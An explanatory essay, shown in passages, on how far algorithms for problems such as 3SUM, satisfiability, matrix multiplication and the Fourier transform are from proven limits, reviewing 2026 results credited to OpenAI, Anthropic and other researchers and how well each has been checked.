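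The algorithm uses reductions that researchers had published as evidence of hardness. These turn both problems into finding which links in a sparse network belong to triangles, which amounts to computing scattered entries in the product of two matrices. The new algorithm follows a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 for computing all the entries, but leaves out every operation that contributes only to unwanted ones. Researchers had proved that 3SUM needs n² steps and shortest paths n³ in certain restricted models, but the new algorithm uses operations that those models exclude, just as radix sort uses operations that the comparison model of sorting excludes.

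For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the 3SUM algorithm would save less than 2% of the running time even if its constant factor were as small as the textbook method's.

The evidence for these two refutations is strong. Both authors are specialists who take responsibility for the paper, and Claude checked the main results in Lean. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) also achieves a running time below n², using a different method that extends to finding k numbers that sum to zero, for every odd k.

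On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes both ETH and SETH. For any fixed clause length, it counts the solutions of a formula in about 2^(Cn log log n/√log n) steps, for some constant C. Since log log n/√log n tends to zero as n grows, the exponent is eventually smaller than δn for every fixed δ > 0.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of the method with a small example. The clauses "a or b" and "b or c" together have five solutions. Because they share b, we can't count the solutions to each clause separately and multiply. The method replaces b in the second clause with a mixture, (1 − T) times b plus T times c. The count then depends on T, and in this example it is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only c, so the problem splits into parts with three solutions and one, and the count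 is 3 × 1 = 3. This value and the slope, −2, are enough to recover the true count of 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, the algorithm chooses several values of T at which the problem nearly splits, and reconstructs a more complicated curve.

None of this speeds up a real program. OpenAI's preprint gives no value for C. Dias and Lima calculate that if C were 3, the general bound would beat exhaustive search only above about 10¹²⁶ variables. They also trace the constants through the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and find that it guarantees an improvement only when the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

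Checking of these two refutations is less far along. Both companies published machine-checked versions in Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's version covers a slightly weaker bound than the written paper, but that bound still refutes ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising an independent review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that nobody should take their participation as certification. Dias and Lima described the review as still under way.

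### What survives

NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports the theorist Daniel Lokshtanov's estimate that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, think the damage is much smaller. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent grows like n log log n/√log n, which eventually exceeds n^c for every such c.

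Under this hypothesis the limits on the commenter's examples hardly change. ETH ruled out colouring a network with three colours in 2^(δn) steps for arbitrarily small δ, and the older hypothesis rules out 2^(n^0.99). Under either hypothesis, the exponent for travelling salesman tours among points on a plane cannot be much smaller than √n. Some finer distinctions do disappear, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives the example of choosing one point from each row of a k-by-k grid so that all the chosen points are linked. ETH implied that the exponent had to grow like k log k, as in exhaustive search, but an exponent proportional to k is now possible again.

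The refutation also does not give faster algorithms for every NP-hard problem. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the obstacle is often a requirement that the solution be connected. Expressing that requirement as a formula takes about n log n variables, which is too many for the new bound to beat 2ⁿ. The same obstacle seems to apply to the general travelling salesman problem, because a tour has to form a single loop.

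The limit on edit distance still has some support. Brunner and colleagues point out that one version of SETH remains open, in which clauses can be any length and their number can grow much faster than the number of variables. The reduction to orthogonal vectors does not depend on clause length. An algorithm for edit distance that lowered the exponent in n² by a fixed amount would therefore contradict this version as well, as Backurs and Indyk's original theorem implied.

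For short vectors, whose length is only a constant times log n, the limit now rests directly on the conjecture that no algorithm finds orthogonal pairs in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that this conjecture is still open but no longer has support from SETH. According to *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (2025), theorists also derived it from a conjecture about finding fully linked groups in hypergraphs, which are networks whose links join three or more points. That second conjecture may be false too, as a November preprint is titled *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026). Chukhin does prove, without any conjecture, that circuits of fixed depth need nearly n² gates to find orthogonal pairs when the vectors are slightly longer. This is only modest evidence for the limit, because ordinary programs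 can do much that such circuits cannot.

Other researchers are trying to base these limits on new assumptions. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the n² limits for edit distance and similar problems from a different assumption about satisfiability.

### Approximate answers

The refutations leave one important group of limits alone, those on approximation, because the main results assume only P ≠ NP.

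An approximation algorithm for 3-SAT tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A clause with three different variables fails under one of the eight ways to set them, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of such clauses on average. An algorithm can guarantee this fraction by setting the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that keeps the expected number of satisfied clauses higher. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that doing better is NP-hard. For any fixed ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm that satisfied a fraction 7/8 + ε of the clauses in every satisfiable formula would show that P = NP.

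Set cover has an equally simple algorithm, which repeatedly picks the group that includes the most people not yet covered. If the best solution uses k groups, one of them must include at least 1/k of the people who remain, so each pick covers at least that fraction of them. With n people, everyone is covered after about k ln n picks (ln is the natural logarithm), which is about ln n times the minimum. In 2014 Irit Dinur and David Steurer completed a proof that guaranteeing a slightly smaller factor, such as 0.99 ln n, is NP-hard.

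These results support the commenter's remark that simple approximation methods from the 1970s can already be the best possible. But the guarantees describe the worst inputs. For a million people, ln n is about 14, so the guarantee allows a solution about 14 times as large as necessary, though nobody who uses the method expects one that large. On real inputs, software can find much better solutions than the guarantee by exploiting regularities that the worst inputs lack.

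The known algorithms for the closest vector problem are far from the known limits. The problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a target, where a lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of n given vectors. In August 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is NP-hard to guarantee a lattice point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest. This factor is only about 1.017 at n = 1,000, but earlier proofs could not reach any fixed power of n. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, was struck that the proof needs no extra conjecture, since theorists often use one for such results.

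Others improved the exponent almost at once. The lattice specialist Chris Peikert described on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever how a model raised it just by improving the bookkeeping. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^{1/8−ϵ}*, a preprint from 12 August 2026, claims a factor close to n^(1/8), and Song's *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^{1/2-ε}* (2026) claims one close to √n. Neither has been peer reviewed. If Song is right, this line of work is nearly finished, because Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2004 that NP-hardness much beyond √n would have consequences almost as surprising as P = NP. Known polynomial-time algorithms guarantee only a factor that grows almost exponentially with n, and these proofs would not rule out much better ones.

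### Attention in transformers

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, contain a step that looks like the orthogonal vectors problem. For each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input sequence, the network computes three short vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The attention step compares every query with every key by multiplying matching entries and adding them up. For each query, it then averages the n values, weighting each value by the exponential of the result for its key. Doing this directly takes about n² comparisons.

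In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that, when the vectors have length proportional to log n, the time needed to approximate this step to high accuracy depends on B, the largest size of any entry. If B grows more slowly than √log n, an algorithm can compute the approximation in almost linear time. If B is a large enough multiple of √log n and SETH is true, no algorithm can do so in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero.

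The size of the entries matters because it limits how unequal the weights can be. When the entries are small, a polynomial of low degree approximates the exponential function well. The n-by-n table of weights is then close to the product of two thin matrices, and a program can combine these with the values without writing out the table. When the entries are large, one weight can exceed the sum of all the others in its row. The output then shows whether some query has an unusually close match among the keys, and finding such close pairs is about as hard as finding orthogonal vectors.

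Lijie Chen and Williams made that last connection precise in 2019, so the limit on attention holds if the conjecture about short orthogonal vectors is true, even if SETH is false. But the limit has less support than the one on edit distance, because the surviving version of SETH directly covers only longer vectors.

In 2025, Shreya Gupta and colleagues published a method for vectors of fixed length d that takes about n^(2−1/d) steps even when the entries are large. With d = 64, a common size, and a million tokens, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 1.24, ignoring constant factors. They also showed that under SETH the exponent returns to 2 if d grows with n, even extremely slowly. The same year, Alman and Hantao Yu studied whether attention could be replaced altogether. They proved, under the same kind of conjecture, that no network that runs in n^(2−ε) time can find the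 most similar pair in a large set of documents, which a transformer can do. A faster architecture would therefore fail at this task on the worst inputs, though it might still do well on ordinary text.

All these results leave considerable room for improvement. They ignore constant factors, and programmers have made exact attention several times faster by moving less data in and out of memory, without reducing the number of comparisons. The threshold is also hard to apply to a real model. For a million tokens √log n is about 4.5, but the theorem does not give the constant in front of it. For short inputs, attention is a small part of the computation. In GPT-3, with 2,048 tokens and internal vectors of length 12,288, the part that grows as n² took about 3% as much arithmetic as the multiplications by the network's weights. With 200,000 tokens in the same network, it would take nearly three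 times as much arithmetic as those multiplications.

### How much weight the conjectures can bear

Before October 2026, the main evidence for the specific conjectures was that able people had tried for decades to refute them and failed. This evidence turned out to be weak. The 3SUM algorithm adapts matrix multiplication techniques that were published by 1982, and the reductions it relies on appeared from 2010 onwards. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to adapt other matrix multiplication methods in the same way, without success.

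Expert opinion was also divided. In a 2019 poll, 88% of respondents believed P ≠ NP, but confidence in the stronger conjectures was less widespread. Paturi told AFP that the refutation of ETH surprised him, while Williams, a long-standing public sceptic, felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

People can easily mistake the lack of a known faster method for proof that none exists. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, found this kind of mistake in a journal article that claimed to prove P ≠ NP. The article's argument depended on an unjustified assumption about every possible satisfiability algorithm. Premise 2 of the 2011 argument could contain a similar mistake wherever its only support is that no one has improved on the known algorithms for a long time.

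However, the refutations are only weak evidence that large practical gains were available. The 3SUM exponent fell by 0.0008, and the satisfiability algorithm beats exhaustive search only on inputs too large for any computer to handle. The old conjectures still accurately describe the programs available today. Other researchers published faster 3SUM algorithms within weeks, and nobody knows how much further the exponents will fall. The October algorithms do not contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis, but that does not make it a safe replacement for ETH, because theorists already knew this when they returned to it after the refutation.

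No 2026 result weakens the case for P ≠ NP as directly. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would need an exponent proportional to log n, and the exponent in the new algorithms is still almost proportional to n. A proof of P ≠ NP also seems distant. In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), the complexity theorist Michael Sipser said there was "no road map". The commenter's claim that the hardest problems have no efficient exact algorithm is therefore about as credible as it was in 2011, but the more specific claims about how slow exact algorithms must be are much less secure.

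## How close matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform are to their limits

The LessWrong commenter believed there was little room for faster ways to compute determinants and Fourier transforms. In two preprints from November 2026, OpenAI claims to have found how fast the computation required for each must grow with the size of the input.

Work by Baur and Strassen implies that computing determinants and multiplying matrices have the same exponent, ω, so the determinant question reduces to one about matrix multiplication. For every number X above ω, some algorithm multiplies two n-by-n matrices in at most a constant times n^X steps, and for any X below ω, no algorithm does. The constant can depend on X and may become enormous as X approaches ω.

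### Strassen's seven multiplications

The textbook method computes each entry of the product by multiplying the entries of a row of the first matrix by the matching entries of a column of the second and adding up the results. For n-by-n matrices, each of the n² entries takes n multiplications, so the total is n³, or eight for 2-by-2 matrices.

In 1969 Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the seven products are:

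- P₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- P₂ = (c + d)e
- P₃ = a(f − h)
- P₄ = d(g − e)
- P₅ = (a + b)h
- P₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- P₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇ and P₃ + P₅, and the bottom row is P₂ + P₄ and P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆. The top-right entry, for example, is correct because P₃ + P₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh.

None of these formulas requires xy to equal yx, so they still work when the eight letters stand for matrices. A program can therefore split each of two large matrices into four blocks, multiply the matrices using seven half-sized products, and compute each of those products the same way. Each doubling of n multiplies the number of multiplications by seven. When n = 2ᵏ, the total is 7ᵏ, which equals n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807.

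For matrices with 1,024 rows, Strassen's method reduces the number of multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million, but it also needs 18 additions or subtractions of blocks at every level. In total, the textbook method takes about 2.15 billion operations and Strassen's takes about 1.97 billion, a saving of only 8%. Programs that use Strassen's method do better by applying it for a few levels and then switching to the textbook method for the small blocks.

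Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying 2-by-2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications, so a better exponent has to come from larger blocks. These are difficult to analyse, and even the 3-by-3 case remains unsolved, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). The best known 3-by-3 method uses 23 multiplications, and the proved lower bound is 19.

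### The records up to August 2026

The exponent ω fell quickly at first. Arnold Schönhage lowered it to about 2.52 in 1981 by showing that a formula for computing several separate matrix products at once bounds the exponent, just as a formula for one product does. If r multiplications are enough for p separate products of q-by-q matrices, then p × q^ω is at most r. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Winograd had lowered the exponent to 2.3755.

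They started from a formula that replaces 3q + 3 multiplications with q + 2, with an error that can be made as small as one likes. With q = 6, it replaces 21 multiplications with eight. The 3q + 3 multiplications form six tiny matrix products, but these share entries, so Schönhage's rule doesn't apply to them. The laser method, which Strassen had introduced in 1986, removes the overlap. It nests the formula inside itself many times, which produces a huge number of overlapping products, and then sets some entries to zero so that the remaining products share none.

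Later records came from keeping more of the products. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lists the most recent ones as 2.371866 in 2023, 2.371552 in 2024 and 2.371339 in 2025, and lowers the bound to 2.371177. Deciding which products to keep is an optimisation problem, and Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues solved a version with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. Gradient descent alone achieved about 60% of the improvement. The rest came after AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs, refined the optimisation algorithm. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* wrongly gives 2.371177 as OpenAI's result of October 2026.

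These gains are tiny. If the constants were equal, the August 2026 record would save 0.15% of the work compared with the previous one for matrices with 10,000 rows, and all the progress since 1990 would save about 4%. When the exponent's fall from 2.376 to 2.373 became news, a reader of Aaronson's blog (2011) asked how large a matrix must be for the new exponent to halve the work, and the answer is about 10¹⁰⁰ rows.

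Part of the reason is that the method has limits. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the standard analysis of Coppersmith and Winograd's formula could never reach an exponent below 2.3725. The 2023 record got past this barrier by treating the three matrices (the two factors and their product) differently, which the proof had not allowed for. According to *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, broad generalisations of the method cannot go below about 2.3078. Josh Alman showed in 2019 that no way of extracting matrix products from this formula can prove an exponent below about 2.168. So the decades of tiny improvements were much better evidence of the limits of this approach than of how fast matrices can be multiplied.

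### Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices

Applying Strassen's formulas twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method that uses 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every entry is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Other researchers later found versions that work in any number system that allows division by 2, including the real and rational numbers. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tried 54 matrix sizes, matching the best known result for 38 and improving on it for 14.

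The record of 48 applies only to methods that never swap the order of the factors in a multiplication, which is a requirement for working on blocks. Abraham Waksman published a method with 46 multiplications in 1970 for matrices of single numbers, where xy = yx, but it does not work recursively on larger matrices.

Used recursively, the 48-multiplication method has an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.792, slightly better than Strassen's 2.807, but it needs more additions. One later version takes about 12.1 × n^2.792 operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices, while Strassen's original method takes about 7 × n^2.807, so the newer method would need fewer operations only for matrices with about 10¹⁶ rows or more. Isaac Grosof, commenting on Aaronson's post *Postdocs, matrix multiplication, and WSJ*, says the best exponent among methods that someone might conceivably run is 2.774, from Alexey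 Smirnov's method for multiplying a 3-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-6 one.

### The upper bound of 9/4

OpenAI abandoned Coppersmith and Winograd's formula. In a preprint dated 24 September 2026, its model proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is less than 2.258 for complex numbers. In another, dated 2 October, it lowered the bound to 2.25.

The new proof begins with polynomials. The school method uses ab multiplications to multiply a polynomial with a coefficients by one with b coefficients, but a + b − 1 are enough. A program can evaluate both polynomials at a + b − 1 points, multiply the two values at each point, and find the polynomial that passes through the results. When one polynomial has a single coefficient, the product is a number times a list of numbers, which is the simplest kind of matrix product. The aim is to turn products of long polynomials, which take few multiplications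 this way, into as many of these simple products as possible.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains two exchange rules that make this possible. Both concern products that share one polynomial, *f*, which has *a* coefficients. The first replaces two products of *f* and a *b*-coefficient polynomial with one product of *f* and a (*b* + 1)-coefficient polynomial and one of *f* and a (*b* − 1)-coefficient polynomial. The second replaces a product of *f* and a polynomial with 3*b* + *a* − 1 coefficients with three shorter products. Two of these use the lowest *b* and the highest *b* coefficients of the long polynomial. The third, with its input and output exchanged, fits into the gap between them through a formula whose error shrinks to zero.

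The rules give a useful result even when f has only two coefficients. Multiplying f by another two-coefficient polynomial takes three multiplications. Given many such products, the first rule can convert every three of them into one product with a four-coefficient polynomial and two with single coefficients. The second rule splits the four-coefficient product into three with single coefficients, so three products become five. After a further step that separates the products from the f they share, the calculation gives (2 × 5/3)^ω ≤ 3³, so ω is at most about 2.74, which is lower than Strassen's exponent.

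The full proof uses longer polynomials and applies the rules to the inputs and the output in turn. There are infinitely many ways to combine the rules, but with a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s, one can find the best exponent, 9/4, without writing out the combination. The same approach works even better for long, thin matrices. It multiplies an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² one in only slightly more than n⁴ steps. The answer has n⁴ entries, so the exponent for that shape can hardly be improved.

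The evidence for the upper bound is strong. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI published a Lean proof for complex numbers. Amanov and colleagues proved the bound again for every field, that is, every number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues did the same by a different method in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026). OpenAI's argument shows that suitable algorithms exist without constructing them. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that uses only integer arithmetic. None of this work had been peer reviewed as of October, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), but several groups of specialists have now worked through the main ideas and reached the same bound.

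Amanov and colleagues also showed that no combination of these ingredients can produce an exponent below 9/4. By itself, this is the same kind of barrier as those for the laser method, and someone might have got past it with a different starting point.

### The claimed lower bound

On 24 November OpenAI claimed in a 111-page preprint that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4 over every field. If this is right, no algorithm can reach the exponent of 2 that many researchers had hoped for and expected. Chris Umans, one of those researchers, said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) that in this area "it's hard to distinguish scientific thinking from wishful thinking".

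Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines the proof, which uses an apparently unrelated problem called element distinctness: checking whether all the items in a list are different. A network of simple components can solve it by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. The model derives a minimum size for networks that solve the problem, counting both components and wires. It then supposes that some matrix multiplication method has an exponent below 9/4. This method would supply algebraic identities for merging many networks, each with its own list, into one smaller network that shares table lookups between the lists. Repeated merging would push the size below the minimum, so the method cannot exist. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* adds that a companion paper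 on the geometry of Strassen's theory provides the groundwork.

The preprint also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and multiplications by fixed numbers are not counted. For 4-by-4 matrices this means at least 12, which is too low to settle whether 48 is the fewest possible. Markus Bläser proved a bound of about 2.5n² in 2001, and the new one is stronger only above 625 rows. At 10,000 rows, the new bound is 500 million, twice Bläser's.

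### What has been checked

Reports differ on how much of the lower bound OpenAI translated into Lean. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* and Mediafax report that the Lean version covers only circuits without division. Kasanmascheff reports that it covers the exponent even when division is allowed. They may be describing different versions of the files.

In 1973 Strassen showed how to remove the divisions from a circuit for matrix multiplication, at least over infinite fields such as the real numbers, while increasing the number of operations by only a constant factor. Division therefore cannot lower the exponent over those fields, and a proof for circuits without it is enough. The disagreement still matters for the bound for particular sizes, because a constant factor would change it. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI lists that bound as not formalised.

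An AI-assisted audit organised by Carlos Toledo ran the proof for circuits without division through three proof checkers. All three accepted it, so a faulty step is very unlikely. Specialists still have to check that the Lean statement matches the claim in words, but the definition of ω is short enough that they can do this without understanding the rest of the proof.

Human checking has barely begun. Kasanmascheff reports that, as of 26 November, The File had found no published assessment of the lower bound by outside mathematicians. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research output that may contain mistakes, and Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial'* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers over a sign error. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that those three had no Lean proofs, so the withdrawals are no reason to distrust the results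 that have them.

### Sun's rival claim

The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun (2026) claims in *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* that ω is exactly 2 over every field, which contradicts the lower bound. Kasanmascheff dates the preprint to September, before OpenAI released either of its 9/4 results.

The two claims conflict for matrices as small as 32 by 32. Both concern approximate formulas, whose error can be made as small as one likes and which are enough to determine ω. Sun claims that an approximate formula with 2,048 multiplications exists for this size, but Dir.bg reports that OpenAI's lower bound for such formulas is n^(9/4), which means at least 2,436 multiplications when n is 32. Sun's formula would give an exponent of at most 2.2. For larger powers of two, Sun's count stays at twice the number of entries in the answer, so the exponent would fall towards 2.

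Neither claim has been peer-reviewed, but Sun's has much less support. After Sun's preprint, specialists including Amanov and colleagues in October and Doğan and colleagues in November still presented 9/4 as a major advance, which it would not have been if ω = 2 were established. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* treats ω = 2 as hypothetical. Sun's result would also make an exponent of 2 possible without division, which would contradict the statement that the three proof checkers accepted.

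The conflict should be easy to resolve. A computer can check whether a formula for 32-by-32 matrices is correct by comparing about a billion coefficients, and Sun's paper includes data for reconstructing its formulas. If one of them passed, the lower bound would be wrong despite the Lean proof. Until someone reports such a check, 9/4 is by far the more credible value.

### A circuit bound inside the matrix paper

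The minimum size for element distinctness may matter more than the matrix result. Ryan Williams and Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir noticed that the element distinctness bound implies a minimum size for general Boolean circuits that grows faster than n, unlike earlier bounds for specific problems in NP. According to Fakti.bg, their analysis gives a minimum of about n(log n)^a gates, for some constant a > 0.

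The size of this improvement depends on a, which the reports do not give. If a were 0.1, the factor (log n)^a would be only 1.4 for a billion input bits. A circuit that sorts the list and compares neighbours needs about n log n gates in theory, so the gap between the limit and this method is at most a factor of log n, or about 30 for a billion bits. Element distinctness is therefore one of the few natural problems for which a general limit on circuits comes close to a known method.

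Infobae, relaying a New Scientist article of 4 December, reports that Zamir is sure the circuit bound is correct because it takes little mathematics beyond the part that Lean covers. Zamir also described the paper as confusing, long and badly written, and did not know whether anyone at OpenAI had reviewed it before its release. Williams called the method a completely new framework but could not yet explain exactly how it works. A separate preprint that states the bound appeared on the same day as the article and has also not been peer reviewed. Asked about P versus NP, Zamir suggested that the chance that someone eventually resolves it might have risen from 1% to 5%.

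### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform takes N samples of a signal and computes the strength of N frequencies. Each frequency depends on every sample, so computing them one at a time takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half in the same way, and combines the results with about N operations. There are log N levels of halving, so the total is about N log N. For N = 2²⁰ (about a million samples), this is roughly 50,000 times fewer operations than computing each frequency separately.

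For decades afterwards, people improved only the constant factor. For large N, Cooley and Tukey's method takes about 5N log N additions and multiplications of real numbers. A 1968 method reduced the 5 to 4, and in 2023 Alman and Kevin Rao reached 3.75, which is 25% lower than Cooley and Tukey's figure from 58 years earlier.

In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern had found a reason to think that N log N was the right growth rate. He considered circuits in which each gate multiplies two earlier values by fixed weights, none larger than 1, and adds the results. Each gate can at most double the largest determinant that can be formed from the values computed so far. That determinant starts at 1 and must reach at least N^(N/2), the determinant of the whole Fourier transform, so the circuit needs at least (N/2) log N gates. The argument fails if the weights can be large, and for unrestricted weights nobody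 had a lower bound that grew faster than N.

OpenAI's results concern these unrestricted circuits. A preprint of 25 September 2026 was the first to reduce the power of log N, and *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (2026) improved its numbers slightly. The November preprint reduces the power much further, giving circuits with about N(log N)^(1/2+ε) gates for any fixed ε above zero. It also proves that every circuit needs at least a constant times N√(log N) gates.

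Kasanmascheff describes the faster circuits as sharing work between the outputs, predicting many values with little computation and then correcting the errors, so that the final result is exact. The lower bound follows a strategy that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1977, which divides the connections in a small circuit into short and long paths. If the circuit were too small, the table of weights that defines the transform would be the sum of two simple tables, one from the short paths that is mostly zeros and one from the long paths that is built from a few independent combinations of the inputs. According to the model's argument, the Fourier table cannot be split like this.

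The limit still holds on average when one circuit transforms many separate signals and shares work between them. Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI formalised both Fourier bounds, for single signals and for batches, in Lean. He mentions no outside check of them.

If both results hold, the growth rate is almost exactly settled. For N = 2²⁰, log N is 20, so the new circuits could need at most about √20 ≈ 4.5 times fewer operations than the fast Fourier transform, ignoring constants. For a billion samples, the factor would be only about 5.5.

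### How much speed is left

How much faster matrix multiplication could get depends heavily on which algorithm is the starting point. The table shows the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices with 10,000 rows each, if every constant factor were 1.

| Method or limit | Exponent | Steps at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 170 billion |
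| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | 2.3755 | 3.2 billion |
| Dupont and colleagues, August 2026 | 2.371177 | 3.05 billion |
| OpenAI, upper bound and claimed limit | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Size of the answer | 2 | 100 million |

Reaching the claimed limit saves a factor of about 3 over the August record and a factor of 1,000 over the textbook method. Most programs still use the textbook method, so programming the better algorithms might seem to offer an enormous speedup.

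The constants make this impossible with any method known today. The laser method nests its formula so many times that it saves work only on matrices far too large for any computer to store. *What the Machine Invented* reports that OpenAI's upper-bound proof offers "no competitive finite matrix size", and Mowshowitz's post includes a remark that nobody had found a case where the method is faster in practice. The explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* repeats one fixed formula, as Strassen's does, but a formula with an exponent close to 9/4 may need very large blocks.

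Strassen's method is the exception, and programs sometimes use it for large matrices. Each level of recursion reduces the number of multiplications by one eighth, so two levels save at most a quarter of the work and three at most a third. Extra additions reduce this saving, and rounding errors grow faster than with the textbook method. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, notes that practical speed also depends on memory access, parallel computing and hardware structure. Chips for training neural networks contain circuits built for the textbook method, so a program that uses a different method may run slower overall.

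By contrast, programs already use the fast Fourier transform everywhere, and its constant is small. At a million samples, a replacement would be at most 4.5 times faster before counting its extra steps, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's circuits would be faster overall at any practical size. OpenAI's October release also included a method for multiplying long integers, which people do with Fourier transforms. Its growth rate is slightly lower than that of earlier methods. According to Mowshowitz's post, few people expected this result, and it isn't practical either.

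The 2011 prediction about determinants therefore looks right, though for a reason the commenter could not have known. The closeness of the exponents 2.4 and 2 was a weak argument for it. But if the lower bound of November 2026 is correct, a better algorithm could have been at most about 3 times faster at 10,000 rows, ignoring constants. If Sun is correct instead, the possible speedup was about ten times as large.

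If OpenAI's results hold, the commenter was wrong that N log N is the limit for the Fourier transform, but roughly right about how much this matters, because the improvement is at most a factor of √(log N), which is less than 6 for any signal of up to a billion samples.

Both limits apply to exact answers for arbitrary inputs. If most of a matrix's entries are known to be zero, a program can skip them, and if an approximate product is enough, it can use lower-precision numbers or leave out parts of the calculation. For signals made up of only a few frequencies, methods from 2012 find those frequencies in far fewer than N log N steps. An AI speeding up its own matrix products would not have to compute them exactly, so even a correct proof that ω = 9/4 would not establish how much time it could save.

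## Eighty years of published algorithms

Researchers have studied matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform unusually hard, so these problems may not be typical. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the published history of 113 problems from the 1940s onwards to find out how fast algorithms improve in general. In 2010, scientists advising the US president had claimed that in many areas better algorithms had increased speed far more than better processors had. Their evidence came from a single kind of software, and Sherry and Thompson wanted to know whether it was representative.

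### How the study measured progress

Sherry and Thompson chose 11 areas of computer science that leading universities teach, such as cryptography, databases and robotics. For each area they took one widely cited textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57 textbooks. They included a problem if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper had addressed it. They call the algorithms that solve the same problem a family. From the textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they collected an average of eight algorithms per family.

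An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the family's worst-case asymptotic running time. A change from n² to n log n counts, but a 100-fold speedup from a smaller constant factor does not. Only about 160 of the algorithms published after the first in their family met this standard.

Sherry and Thompson calculate the speed-up from an improved algorithm by picking an input size n and dividing the old number of steps by the new one, ignoring constants. One of their examples is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer is the last three numbers, with a sum of 5. Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977. The obvious method is to add up every possible run. The table shows how the number of steps fell for a list of a million numbers, with times for a machine that performs a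 billion steps per second.

| Method | Growth | Steps at n = 1 million | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, 1977 | n³ | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| Grenander's improvement | n² | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
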